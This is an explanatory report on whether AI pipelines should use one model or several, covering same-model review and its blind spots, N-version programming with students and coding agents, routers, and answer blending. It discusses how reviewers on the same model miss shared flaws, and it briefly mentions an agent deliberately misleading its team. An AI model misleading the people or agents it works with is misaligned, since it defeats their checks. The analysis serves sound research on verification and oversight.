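Security teams divide their work so that one person can catch what another misses. A builder writes the software, a defender strengthens and monitors it, and a breaker attacks it to find flaws. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that this protection weakens when one family of models does all three jobs. If models in that family tend to treat a certain flaw as normal code, the builder may write it, the defender may overlook it, and the breaker may not test for it.

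Existing standards for independent review don't cover the case where the reviewer and the developer use the same model. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard, requires a reviewing organisation to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. A reviewer can meet all three conditions while using the same model as the developer.

Ghanem expresses the argument as a formula. Let *b* be the probability that the builder introduces a flaw in a given task, and *t* the probability that the reviewer misses it. Across all tasks, the share with a flaw that gets through is

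average *b* × average *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

The covariance is positive when the builder and the reviewer tend to struggle with the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are routine, with *b* at 2% and *t* at 10%, and half are difficult, with *b* at 18% and *t* at 50%. The averages are 10% and 30%, so if the failures were independent, flaws would get through on 3% of tasks. Here they get through on 4.6%.

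Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence. Here the reviewer misses 46% of the builder's flaws, because most of them occur in difficult tasks. If it misses 30% of flaws planted evenly across all tasks, the ratio is about 1.5.

Difficult tasks alone can cause a high ratio, so it doesn't prove that the shared model is the cause. A developer could calculate the ratio for a reviewer that runs on another model, using the same flaws. If that ratio is also 1.5, changing the reviewer's model probably won't help.

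Ghanem calls the claim about all three roles a hypothesis, because nobody has measured it directly. Closer evidence comes from models that write code and then test it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) reports that tests a model generated after faulty code detected only 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests generated independently. The tests generated after the code often repeated its mistakes, so the faulty program passed. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only 2.98% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code exposed the bug by failing on the faulty version and passing on the corrected one.

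In these studies, the faulty code itself misled the model, so it might also have misled a different model. The simplest remedy is to write the tests from the requirements, before the tester sees any code.

### When checking is easier than answering

The case against same-model review is weaker when checking an answer takes less skill than producing it. Solving a hard sudoku may require a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit once. A model that can't solve the puzzle can still check the solution, and so can a short program.

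Lu's team found that verification helped more on sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions of fact. A model needs much the same knowledge to check a claim about chemistry from memory as to answer the question itself.

In the financial pipeline, checking that the listed debts add up to the stated total is easier than finding every debt. But the reviewer needs the same accounting rule as the answerer to decide whether the gain from selling a factory counts as regular earnings, so reviewing that decision is as hard as making it.

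### Evidence from outside the model

A reviewer can use tools and documents to get evidence that doesn't come from its model, but each source helps with only a limited question.

| Outside check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | The sum is correct | The wrong numbers went into it |
| Original filing | The figure matches the document | The document is wrong, or the model misreads it |
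| Software test | The program gives the expected result in that case | The expected result is wrong, or another case fails |
| Proof checker | The proof follows from its assumptions | The statement proved isn't the one that matters |

A software test can repeat a model's misunderstanding if the model wrote the expected result, even though a computer runs the test. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) gave models descriptions of what programs should do and inputs that would trigger the programs' faults, but the models' tests still caught at most about 30% of those faults.

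Proof checkers are far stricter, but they too work from a statement that someone has to choose. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, an operating system core with a proof that it meets its specification. The proof relies on assumptions about the hardware and can't show that the specification describes the right behavior. Ghanem would therefore have people make the final decisions about specifications and let machines do much of the checking.

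Automated review can achieve a lot within such limits. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. They also discovered 18 previously unknown flaws in real software. The contest shows that review can be useful without a person at every step, though it didn't test whether one model could do every job.

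Human reviewers aren't automatically independent of the model either. An analyst who reads the model's verdict first may adopt its assumptions, so Ghanem recommends that reviewers form their own view before they see the verdict.

### When a same-model reviewer is worth having

A same-model reviewer is most useful when the answerer's errors are occasional slips, or when the reviewer has evidence the answerer lacked. For example, a new copy of the model with the original filing and a calculator can catch a mistyped figure even though it shares all the answerer's gaps in knowledge. The reviewer should start in a new conversation, and there is little reason to tell it who wrote the draft.

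A model reviewing its own text in a new conversation can also find more errors than a weaker model from another company. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same 30 texts to models from other companies to review. Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the texts, found 27% of the planted errors in a new conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found 20%. GPT-5.4 found 38%, but its overall score, which also penalised false alarms, was not significantly better than Claude's.

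In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Claude review found eight more, while a GPT-5.4 review found 29 more. Part of this gap is luck, since Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three rounds of reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews also did nearly as well as one from each model, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly because it was the better reviewer.

Song's test probably overstates how well same-model review works, because Claude had inserted the errors on purpose rather than making them without recognising them. The test also used an automatic matching program to determine which errors each review had found, and nobody checked the results by hand.

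A reviewer that catches errors can still do more harm than good if it rewrites too much. Suppose it corrects a third of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. If the answerer gets 70 of 100 right, the reviewer fixes ten answers and spoils about four. If the answerer gets 95 right, the reviewer fixes fewer than two and spoils about five. When the answerer is strong, flagging a suspected error and pointing to the page or calculation that contradicts the draft is safer than replacing the answer.

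## If several models write the same program, does a vote remove the errors?

A vote removes errors that only one program makes, but few that several programs share. The best evidence comes from a 1986 experiment with students, which researchers repeated in 2026 with coding agents.

In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification. A computer runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority output. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the method in 1978, hoping that separate teams would make different mistakes. Some safety systems compared the outputs of two versions instead of taking a vote. If the two disagreed, the Airbus A310's wing flap control system disconnected itself, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red.

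Paying several teams to write the same program is expensive, so the method was rarely used outside safety-critical systems. Coding agents can now write the extra versions cheaply.

### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, one in Virginia and one in California, each wrote a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. Each program received up to 100 radar points, checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another.

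Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million inputs. They counted a failure whenever a program crashed or any of its 241 outputs differed from that of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, only about 127 inputs would have caused two or more to fail.

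Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees or 0 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 0-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because computers round numbers. Some other mistakes, such as typing the wrong variable name, didn't cause shared failures.

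Differences in background did little to prevent shared errors. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, and a student with more than ten years of professional experience had some of the same failures as a student with no professional experience.

Avizienis and some of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have prevented most of these faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed to a later NASA study of 20 programs. Those programs were developed by a process close to the one the critics favoured, but they did not fail independently either.

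### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Imagine every program that competent programmers might write from a specification. For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of those programs that fail on it. If we pick two of the programs at random, the probability that both fail on a random input is

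average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

If failures were independent, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely for any real problem.

Suppose 1% of inputs each cause 40% of programs to fail, and the rest cause no failures. The average failure rate is 0.4%, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0016% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.16%, a hundred times as often. A majority vote among three programs lowers the failure rate only from 0.40% to 0.35%.

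A larger vote would do better in this example, because most programs handle even the hard input correctly. If 60% of the programs failed on it, adding more would make the result worse.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a milder hypothetical case, in which an average program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. To reduce failures below one in a billion, a developer would need five programs if they failed independently, but 17 because some inputs are harder than others.

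Programs can fail together even when they contain different mistakes. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the faults in the 27 programs and found that some inputs were special cases that caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. On the same input, two students' programs might fail in different parts.

### The same specification, forty years later

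In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models worked through five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode). Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in total.

As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 tests, and 48 of the 69 attempts did. Of the rest, 12 failed to deliver the required program, five crashed and four gave a wrong output.

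| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program, in a million inputs | 698 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures for a vote of three | 37 | 131 |

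The 1986 averages come from *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000). Failure rates in the two columns are only roughly comparable, because the 1986 inputs followed an estimate of realistic use, while Ron and colleagues drew theirs uniformly from all possible inputs.

In 1986, shared failures were about ten times as common as they would have been if the programs had failed independently. In 2026, the ratio was less than four. Yet voting reduced average failures only threefold in 2026, compared with nineteenfold in 1986. The number of shared failures is a poor guide to the value of a vote because each input counts once, whether two programs fail on it or eighteen do. In 1986, 71% of the shared failures involved only two or three programs, so a random group of three seldom contained two that failed together. In 2026, a large minority of the programs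 had the same bug.

### The circle mistake

That bug affected two conditions that test whether a circle of a given radius can contain three points. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the points and compare its radius with the given one. Many programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points.

A triangle's smallest enclosing circle is the same as its circumcircle if no angle is greater than 90 degrees. Otherwise, the smallest enclosing circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle can be much larger. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three, but the circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, a program with the bug wrongly reports that the points don't fit.

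The mistake rarely changes the output, because the conditions are met if at least one set of three points doesn't fit. A faulty program will usually still reach the right answer if another set really doesn't fit. The mistake caused failures on 419 of the million inputs, so a program with no other fault had a 92% chance of passing the 200 entry tests.

Changing the programming language didn't prevent the mistake, because the mistake is in the choice of method, and a model can write the same method equally well in Pascal, Python or Rust. The mistake also appeared in programs from several agent tools. Models from different companies probably share it because they are trained on much of the same text, and the circumcircle is the best-known circle associated with three points. Ron and colleagues did not test this explanation.

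Ordinary bugs seem to differ more between models. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that models tend to produce different types of bug on the same task. *Unreliable in Practice* (2026) examined 86,726 faulty samples from seven models and found that the types of error varied strongly between models and languages. But all those samples failed to compile or produced an error when run. A basic test often catches such faults, whereas the circle mistake produces a program that runs normally and nearly always gives the right answer.

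Using different tools helped a little. Among pairs of programs from the same tool, 15% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 10% of pairs from different tools. None of the 11 admitted Codex programs failed, which is unlikely to be luck, although they came from at most five models. A developer who had known this could have used a single Codex program and skipped the vote.

### What the vote removed

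Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took the majority output of each. On average, the groups failed on 131 inputs, compared with 387 for single programs. About 68% of the groups had no failures, as did 56% of single programs. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, and the worst single program failed on 10,469.

The number 419 suggests that the remaining failures came almost entirely from the circle mistake. The study doesn't give a full breakdown, but its counts of programs that failed on the same inputs imply that 18 programs had this bug and two others shared a different one. A group of three should then fail if at least two of its members have the same bug:

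| Members of the group | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Two programs with the circle bug and one without | 153 × 30 = 4,590 |
| Three programs with the circle bug | 816 |
| Both programs with the other shared bug, and any third program | 46 |
| Total | 5,452 |

The number of groups that failed is also 5,452 (17,296 − 11,844). If the 5,406 groups in which most programs have the circle bug each fail on 419 inputs, and the other 46 each fail on ten, the mean across all 17,296 groups is 130.99, which exactly matches the published figure. This breakdown is an inference, but the two exact matches make it hard to doubt.

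It also shows which errors the vote removed:

| Cause of failure | Mean per single program | Mean per group of three |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs that several programs shared | 158 | 131 |
| Bugs in one program only | 230 | 0 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

The vote removed every isolated failure but only about a sixth of the shared ones. (The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Most of the isolated failures came from the worst program, which had the circle bug and other faults of its own. Without that program, voting would help much less, with the mean falling from 173 for single programs to 123 for groups of three. The 1986 result also depended heavily on one program. Littlewood and colleagues found that removing the worst of the 27 reduced the benefit of voting from nineteenfold to elevenfold.

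So voting partly protects against choosing a bad program, and it may help less as models improve. Past data are mixed. As Littlewood and colleagues removed more of the worst programs from the 1986 set, the benefit first shrank and then mostly grew. In another experiment, with 20 programs, the benefit ranged from twofold to 64-fold and tended to be smaller where the programs were more reliable.

### Larger votes and automatic alarms

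A vote among more programs would eventually have removed the circle mistake in this experiment, because only 18 of the 48 programs made it. By the same counting method, those programs would outvote the correct ones in 31% of groups of three and 19% of groups of nine. A vote of all 48 would have made no errors on the million inputs. But 48 is a lot of programs to run for a fairly small gain, and a developer can't tell beforehand whether a misunderstanding affects a minority of models or most of them.

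Where stopping is safe, as with the railway signals, running two programs and raising an alarm when they disagree can work better than a vote of three. On average, both programs would fail on the same input 57 times per million inputs, and these failures might raise no alarm. The vote of three gave a wrong answer on 131 inputs per million. However, the two programs would disagree on about 660 inputs per million, and someone or something would have to deal with each alarm, whereas the vote always gives an answer.

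### One specification, with an ambiguity in it

The experiment used only one specification, for a short program full of geometry. Much business software depends less on geometry than on unwritten rules about how a company works, and models might misunderstand those rules more often or in more varied ways. The specification has also been public for decades, so models may have seen it or solutions to it in training.

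Each model wrote only one program in each language, so the study can't show how often a model would repeat the circle mistake if asked again. If a model makes it only occasionally, three programs from that model might be nearly as useful as one program from each of three models. Measuring this would require many programs from each model in the same language.

Thomas (2026), in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, compares models to people who were taught similarly and so make similar oversights. He wants more research before anyone relies on the technique in safety applications, where even 419 failures in a million could be far too many.

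The second shared bug may not be a bug. Two conditions require programs to compare an angle with a threshold, and the specification's glossary lets programs measure the angle in either direction. Both directions give the same answer with exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires programs to use a comparison function that keeps only six significant digits.

Suppose the threshold is 0.0415927 radians and the angle is 0.0415920. Rounded to six significant digits, the angle is smaller than the threshold. Measured the other way round, the angle is 6.2415933 and the threshold is 6.2415927. Both round to 6.24159, so the function treats them as equal and the condition gives a different answer.

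Two programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second method and disagreed with the reference program on ten inputs. Ron and colleagues counted these disagreements as failures, though they attributed them to the ambiguous specification. A vote can hide such a disagreement without showing which answer the customer wanted. A developer who investigates the disagreement can correct the specification for every later version.

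## When does mixing models beat using the best one everywhere?

Mixing models helps when a developer has measured which model does each job best, or can recognise the best of several answers. The gain in most experiments is a few percentage points, and an untested mix can do far worse than one good model.

Developers mix models in three ways:

- Assignment gives each agent function to the model that does it best. The financial pipeline might plan with one company's model and read filings with another's.
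- Routing sends each request to a single model. A program called a router might send questions about charts to one model and questions about contracts to another.
- Collection puts the same question to several models, then picks one of their answers or blends them into a new one.

### Giving each job to the model that does it best

Ye and colleagues used their benchmark results to assign models to jobs in four multi-agent designs. Three were existing systems (AgentVerse, LLM-Debate and DyLAN), and the fourth, X-MAS-Proto, was their own and used all five agent functions. They kept each design's prompts and structure and changed only which of four chat models did each job.

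| Design | Best single-model team | Mixed team | Gain | Gain over the best single-model team in each subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentVerse | 63.72 | 66.06 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| LLM-Debate | 64.33 | 67.29 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| DyLAN | 62.73 | 65.90 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| X-MAS-Proto | 60.14 | 65.85 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

The scores are average accuracies over five tests, in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and finance. The mixed teams beat the best single-model team by 2.3 to 5.7 points. But Ye and colleagues chose a new mix for each subject, so part of the gain came from matching models to subjects. A developer can do that and still run every agent on one model. The last column allows for this by picking the best single-model team in each subject, and the gains fall to between 1.8 and 3.5 points. (Picking those teams after seeing the results slightly favours them.)

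Judging from the scores, each test had about 250 questions, except finance, which had 75. If one team is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the gap between their averages is about 1.5 points, so a gain of 2 or 3 points in one design could be luck. The fact that all four designs improved is stronger evidence, though they answered the same questions, so their gains are not independent.

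The mathematics results are the clearest example of how assigning different models to different roles can help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small specialist, got 10.4% of the mathematics questions right when it filled every role in X-MAS-Proto. The best single-model team got 82.0%, and a mixed team that used the specialist only as one of its answerers got 90.4%.

The largest reported gain comes from a second experiment, which combined a chat model, Qwen2.5-72B, with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. On the 30-question 2024 AIME mathematics contest, X-MAS-Proto answered 7 questions correctly (23%) with the chat model in every role and 21 (70%) with the mix.

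That difference is too large to be luck, but the variety of models probably had little to do with it. The team scored 0 with the reasoning model in every role, and 21 when only the planner was changed. The reasoning model's plans were probably unusable, perhaps because they didn't follow the required format. Ye and colleagues don't report how the reasoning model scores on its own, so we can't tell whether the pipeline was worth building.

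The paper's appendix raises a further doubt. In seven cases across the two experiments, it lists the same model in every role of a supposedly mixed team. Apart from luck, these teams should have scored the same as the single-model teams using those models, but all seven scored higher, by 0.8 to 30 points. For example, LLM-Debate got 39.2% of the science questions right with a "mixed" team listed as all Qwen2.5-32B, and 32.8% with the single-model team of the same model. Either the appendix lists the wrong models or something else changed between the runs. Ye and colleagues don't explain the difference, which makes their smaller gains hard to rely on.

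They also tried five plausible mixes for mathematics, chosen without looking at the benchmark. Three did slightly better than the single-model teams, one did slightly worse than the best single-model team, and one scored only 24.8%. All five gave the small mathematics specialist at least one job, including planning in one mix and combining in another. One badly placed model can greatly lower a pipeline's score, so a developer who mixes models without measuring them in each role risks losing much more than a good mix would gain.

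### Routing each request to one model

A router has to choose a model before it has seen any answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, tested ten routing methods using 33 models and 21 sets of questions. In one part of the study, routers chose among 20 small models of about 7 billion parameters each. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the average results:

| Method | Average accuracy |
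|---|---|
| A random model for each question | 48.8% |
| RouterDC, the lowest-scoring router | 61.3% |
| The best single model | 68.0% |
| The best router | 71.9% |
| The best model for each set of questions, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
| A model that is right, whenever there is one | 91.6% |

The best router beat the best single model by 3.9 points, and three other routers came within 2 points of it. No router did as well as always using the best model for each set of questions. Li and colleagues suggest that routers mostly learn to tell broad kinds of task apart, such as mathematics and coding. If a pipeline's designer already knows which steps involve reading charts and which involve reading contracts, a fixed rule could provide most of the benefit.

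The gap of about 20 points between the best router and perfect choice overstates how much routers could improve, because some of it is luck. If 20 models guess independently on a question with four options, at least one will be right 99.7% of the time, but no router could predict which. Routers also do poorly on questions that few models get right. On the 12% of questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two leading routers scored 25% and 23%.

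Results were worse in the part of the study that used 13 larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several routers, including a commercial one from OpenRouter, neither beat the best single model nor reliably matched it at a lower cost. Adding more models to a router's list brought smaller and smaller gains, and a carefully chosen short list could do better than a long one.

### Blending answers from several models

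In 2024, results from blending several models' answers seemed to be strong evidence for mixing models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that arranges models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the layer before it. Using only open models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o. The score is the share of comparisons in which a judge based on GPT-4 prefers the system's response to one written by GPT-4.

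The benefit might have come from using different models or just from having several answers to combine. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated the two with a method they called Self-MoA, which took six answers from the strongest model, WizardLM-2-8x22B, instead of one from each of six models. The same model combined the answers in both cases.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 score |
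|---|---|
| Average of the six models, each answering alone | 37.3 |
| WizardLM answering alone | 53.1 |
| Blend of answers from six models | 59.1 |
| Blend of six answers from WizardLM | 65.7 |

Both blends beat WizardLM alone, but the blend of only WizardLM's answers did better than the one that included five other models. Those five scored between 25.4 and 43.9, so including them gave the blending model worse answers to work with.

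The researchers then tried three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They tested 13 mixes, using the general-knowledge model to combine the outputs.

| Test | Best specialist alone | Best of the 13 mixes | Six answers from the specialist, general model blends | Six answers from the specialist, specialist blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.0 | 69.0 |
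| Reasoning about code | 49.5 | 47.0 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 69.6 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 69.8 |

On code and mathematics, a single answer from the specialist beat all 13 mixes. This was partly because the general model did the blending, since scores rose by 1.9 and 1.4 points when the specialist did it instead. Even on a combined task built to favour mixing, only two mixes beat Self-MoA, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Across more than 200 experiments, the quality and variety of the answers both improved the blend, but quality mattered more.

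Self-MoA requires the developer to know which model is best for the task. If the candidates are about equally good, or the work is too new to test, a mix of models protects against choosing badly.

### How good a selector has to be

A system that mixes models can either pick one of their answers or blend them all. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) argue in *When Agents Disagree* that studies of mixing reached opposite conclusions because the benefit of using different models depends on how well the system chooses among their answers.

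Their model scores a selector from 0 to 1. A selector with a quality of 0 does no better than choosing at random, and one with a quality of 1 always finds the best answer. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

team mean + selector quality × (team's best answer − team mean)

The team mean is the average quality of all the answers. The team's best answer is the quality of the best answer to each question, averaged over questions. Mixing beats a single call to the best model when

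selector quality > (best model's mean − team mean) / (team's best answer − team mean)

Suppose the best model averages 0.70, the three models in a team average 0.62, and the best of the team's three answers averages 0.80. The threshold for selector quality is then (0.70 − 0.62)/(0.80 − 0.62), or about 0.44. The team would average 0.73 with a selector quality of 0.6, which beats the best model, but only 0.67 with a selector quality of 0.3.

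Real selectors fall on both sides of that threshold. In the test by Suvarna and colleagues described earlier, in which models chose among 32 attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 had a selector quality of 0.53 and the much smaller Tmax-9B had 0.31. Selector quality depends on the set of attempts, so a developer has to measure it on the team's own answers.

The same arithmetic applies to routers. The averages for the 20 small models give a selector quality threshold of 0.45. The best router scored 0.54 and RouterDC scored 0.29.

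This model's weak point is its assumption that several answers from one language model are too alike for a selector to gain anything. All 32 attempts in Suvarna's test came from GLM-5.2, yet choosing perfectly among them would have succeeded twice as often as choosing at random. Self-MoA's gain also came entirely from using several answers from a single model.

If repeated answers do differ, mixing has to beat the best model with the same number of tries and an equally good selector. The threshold then becomes

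(best model's mean − team mean) / (best model's mean − team mean + team's best answer − best repeated answer)

If the best of three answers from the best model averages 0.76, the threshold in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.04), or 0.67. If it averages 0.80, the same as the team's best answer, no selector can make mixing the better choice.

### An experiment on picking and blending

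Maryanskyy and colleagues tested their idea on 42 tasks, including debugging, fiction, medical ethics and summarising. Each team produced three answers, and in most designs a panel of three other models picked one. The panel then compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 0.5 means the team was no better than one call to Opus.

| Team | Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
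|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges pick | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus | Judges pick | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Team members vote | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet blends | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges pick | 0.93 | 0.73 |

The original judges first picked an answer and then scored it, so their tastes counted twice. With independent judges, the gaps between the main designs shrank by 53% to 67%. The mixed team's lead over three copies of Opus, for example, fell from 0.30 to 0.11. (The paper describes this as a fall in the win rates themselves, but its figures fit the gaps.)

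The independent panel often did not distinguish between the answers. One of its three judges called 99.6% of comparisons a tie, so the researchers left that judge out of the main results. The other two called ties in 77% and 50% of comparisons. No people rated the answers.

A more basic problem is that every comparison was with Opus. If the judges simply preferred GPT-5.4's answers, a single call to GPT-5.4 might have won as often as the mixed team. Developers need to know whether the team beats its strongest member, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test this.

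The team with Claude Haiku, a weaker and cheaper model, did best and cost 60% less than the team with GPT-5.4. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that a weak answer makes the best one easier to spot. They hadn't planned this comparison, and replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku changed both the strength of the team and the number of companies whose models it used, so the result needs repeating.

Maryanskyy and colleagues' explanation of why blending did badly doesn't fit the earlier studies well. They treat a blending model as a selector with a quality of about 0, so its results should be no better than the average answer it reads. In the experiment by Li, Lin and colleagues, the six models averaged 37.3 and the blend scored 59.1, higher than the best of them. A blending model writes a new answer, so it can combine good points from several drafts as well as muddle them. Maryanskyy and colleagues call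 their account of the conflict a hypothesis, and they didn't repeat either of the earlier experiments.

### More agents, different agents or better agents

Several 2026 studies compare using different models with using one model repeatedly. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two different agents can match 16 identical ones. Across seven tests, votes among 16 identical agents averaged 65.3%, while two agents with different models and different personas (instructions such as "You are a careful logician") averaged 67.7%. When only the models differed, it took four agents to beat the 16.

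The 65.3% is an average over three teams, one each for small models from Qwen, Llama and Mistral, but a developer would use the best of the three. If the teams had scored 75%, 65% and 56%, the average would still be 65.3%, but the pair of different agents would trail the best team by 7 points. Larger varied teams reached 76.9%, and their lead is harder to explain by averaging, though part of it came from the personas.

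In *Which Models Work Well Together?*, Teng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a tougher baseline. They chose teams of three from 11 small models and tested them on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Average accuracy on seven tests |
|---|---|
| Best single model, majority of three answers | 71.9% |
| The three most accurate models | 74.7% |
| Three models chosen for accuracy and different errors | 75.5% |
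| GPT-4o alone | 79.1% |

Using three good models instead of one added 2.8 points. Choosing them for their different errors added only 0.8 points, partly because on four of the seven tests this method picked the same three models as choosing by accuracy alone. On six further tests, choosing for different errors added 0.3 points.

Mixing beat repeated answers here, whereas Self-MoA had the opposite result. The selector formula suggests the results differ because mixing lowers the average score more when the models are further apart in quality. Teng's teams contained the strongest models in the pool, so adding the second and third probably lowered the average only slightly. The mix in the AlpacaEval experiment included five models that scored well below the best one, and the weakest scored less than half as much.

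The last row of the table shows that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat the best team of small models by 3.6 points on its own. A developer can therefore gain more from replacing weak models with a stronger one than from combining them well.

Letting agents talk can waste the advantage of a mixed team. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams that organised themselves did 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their expert member, even when the agents were told which member was the expert. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and the others', and larger teams compromised more. Compromising gave them some protection against a member that deliberately misled the team.

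Discussion also narrows the range of ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents write research proposals and measured the effective number of distinct ideas. This was about 3.1 for groups of three and only about 3.3 for groups of seven, so the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Groups started with more varied ideas when their members wrote separately before talking. Most of the groups ran on one model, but the researchers report that groups mixing DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved similarly. These results are another reason to collect the agents' answers before they read one another's.

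### What a mixed system costs to run

The experiments measured accuracy and sometimes the price of the calls, but not the work of keeping a mixed system running, which could easily outweigh a gain of 2 or 3 points.

Each model needs its own prompts and tests. Whenever a provider updates one of the models, the developer has to check that it is still the best choice for its job. The lead on Artificial Analysis's overall index changed twice within three weeks in autumn 2026, so even a choice of model for each job based on careful measurements may soon be out of date.

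Hand-offs between models can also fail, for example when a planner writes its questions as a table that another company's model misreads. If each of the four hand-offs in the financial pipeline fails an extra 1% of the time, about 4% of the reports will be spoiled, which is more than most of the gains in Ye's chat-model experiment. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that coordination errors and communication overhead can make teams worse than a single agent on work whose steps depend closely on one another. Using one model throughout doesn't remove these problems, but the system's developers only have to learn how one model behaves.

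Using a second provider also means trusting another company. If the planner and the answerers run on different companies' models, both companies may receive the client's confidential documents, and an outage at either can stop the report. Using several models from one company avoids some of these risks but gives less protection from a fault in that company's service.

### Doubts about the case against monoculture

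Some of the enthusiasm for mixing models comes from a wider worry about algorithmic monoculture, in which employers who share one screening program all reject the same applicants. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the problem is smaller than critics suppose, although Raghavan helped to formalise the idea.

One of their replies is that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants will be left without a job whichever programs employers use. This doesn't apply to a pipeline, because its number of errors isn't fixed. A reviewer can catch a wrong debt figure without another figure becoming wrong.

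Separate algorithms tend to make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of using several. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination, because the outcomes depend directly on its ranking. Similarly, an auditor has fewer interactions to examine when a pipeline runs on one model.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a single algorithm can combine the information from many. They simulated employers choosing among 1,000 applicants whose quality they could only estimate. The employers hired the best people when they all used the average of their separate estimates. They did almost as well when each used its own estimate, and worst when they all used the same single estimate, without averaging.

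In a pipeline, the equivalent of that average would be a system that combines answers from several models, which is itself a mixed-model pipeline. So the simulation supports pooling separate sources of information. But it assumes that the estimates have independent errors, and language models' errors are far from independent.

### When one model is still the better choice

A fair comparison gives the single model the same budget as the mix. If the mix uses three calls and a judge, the best model should also get three calls and the same judge. The developer should also test a single call to the best model, because some pipelines do worse than one direct answer.

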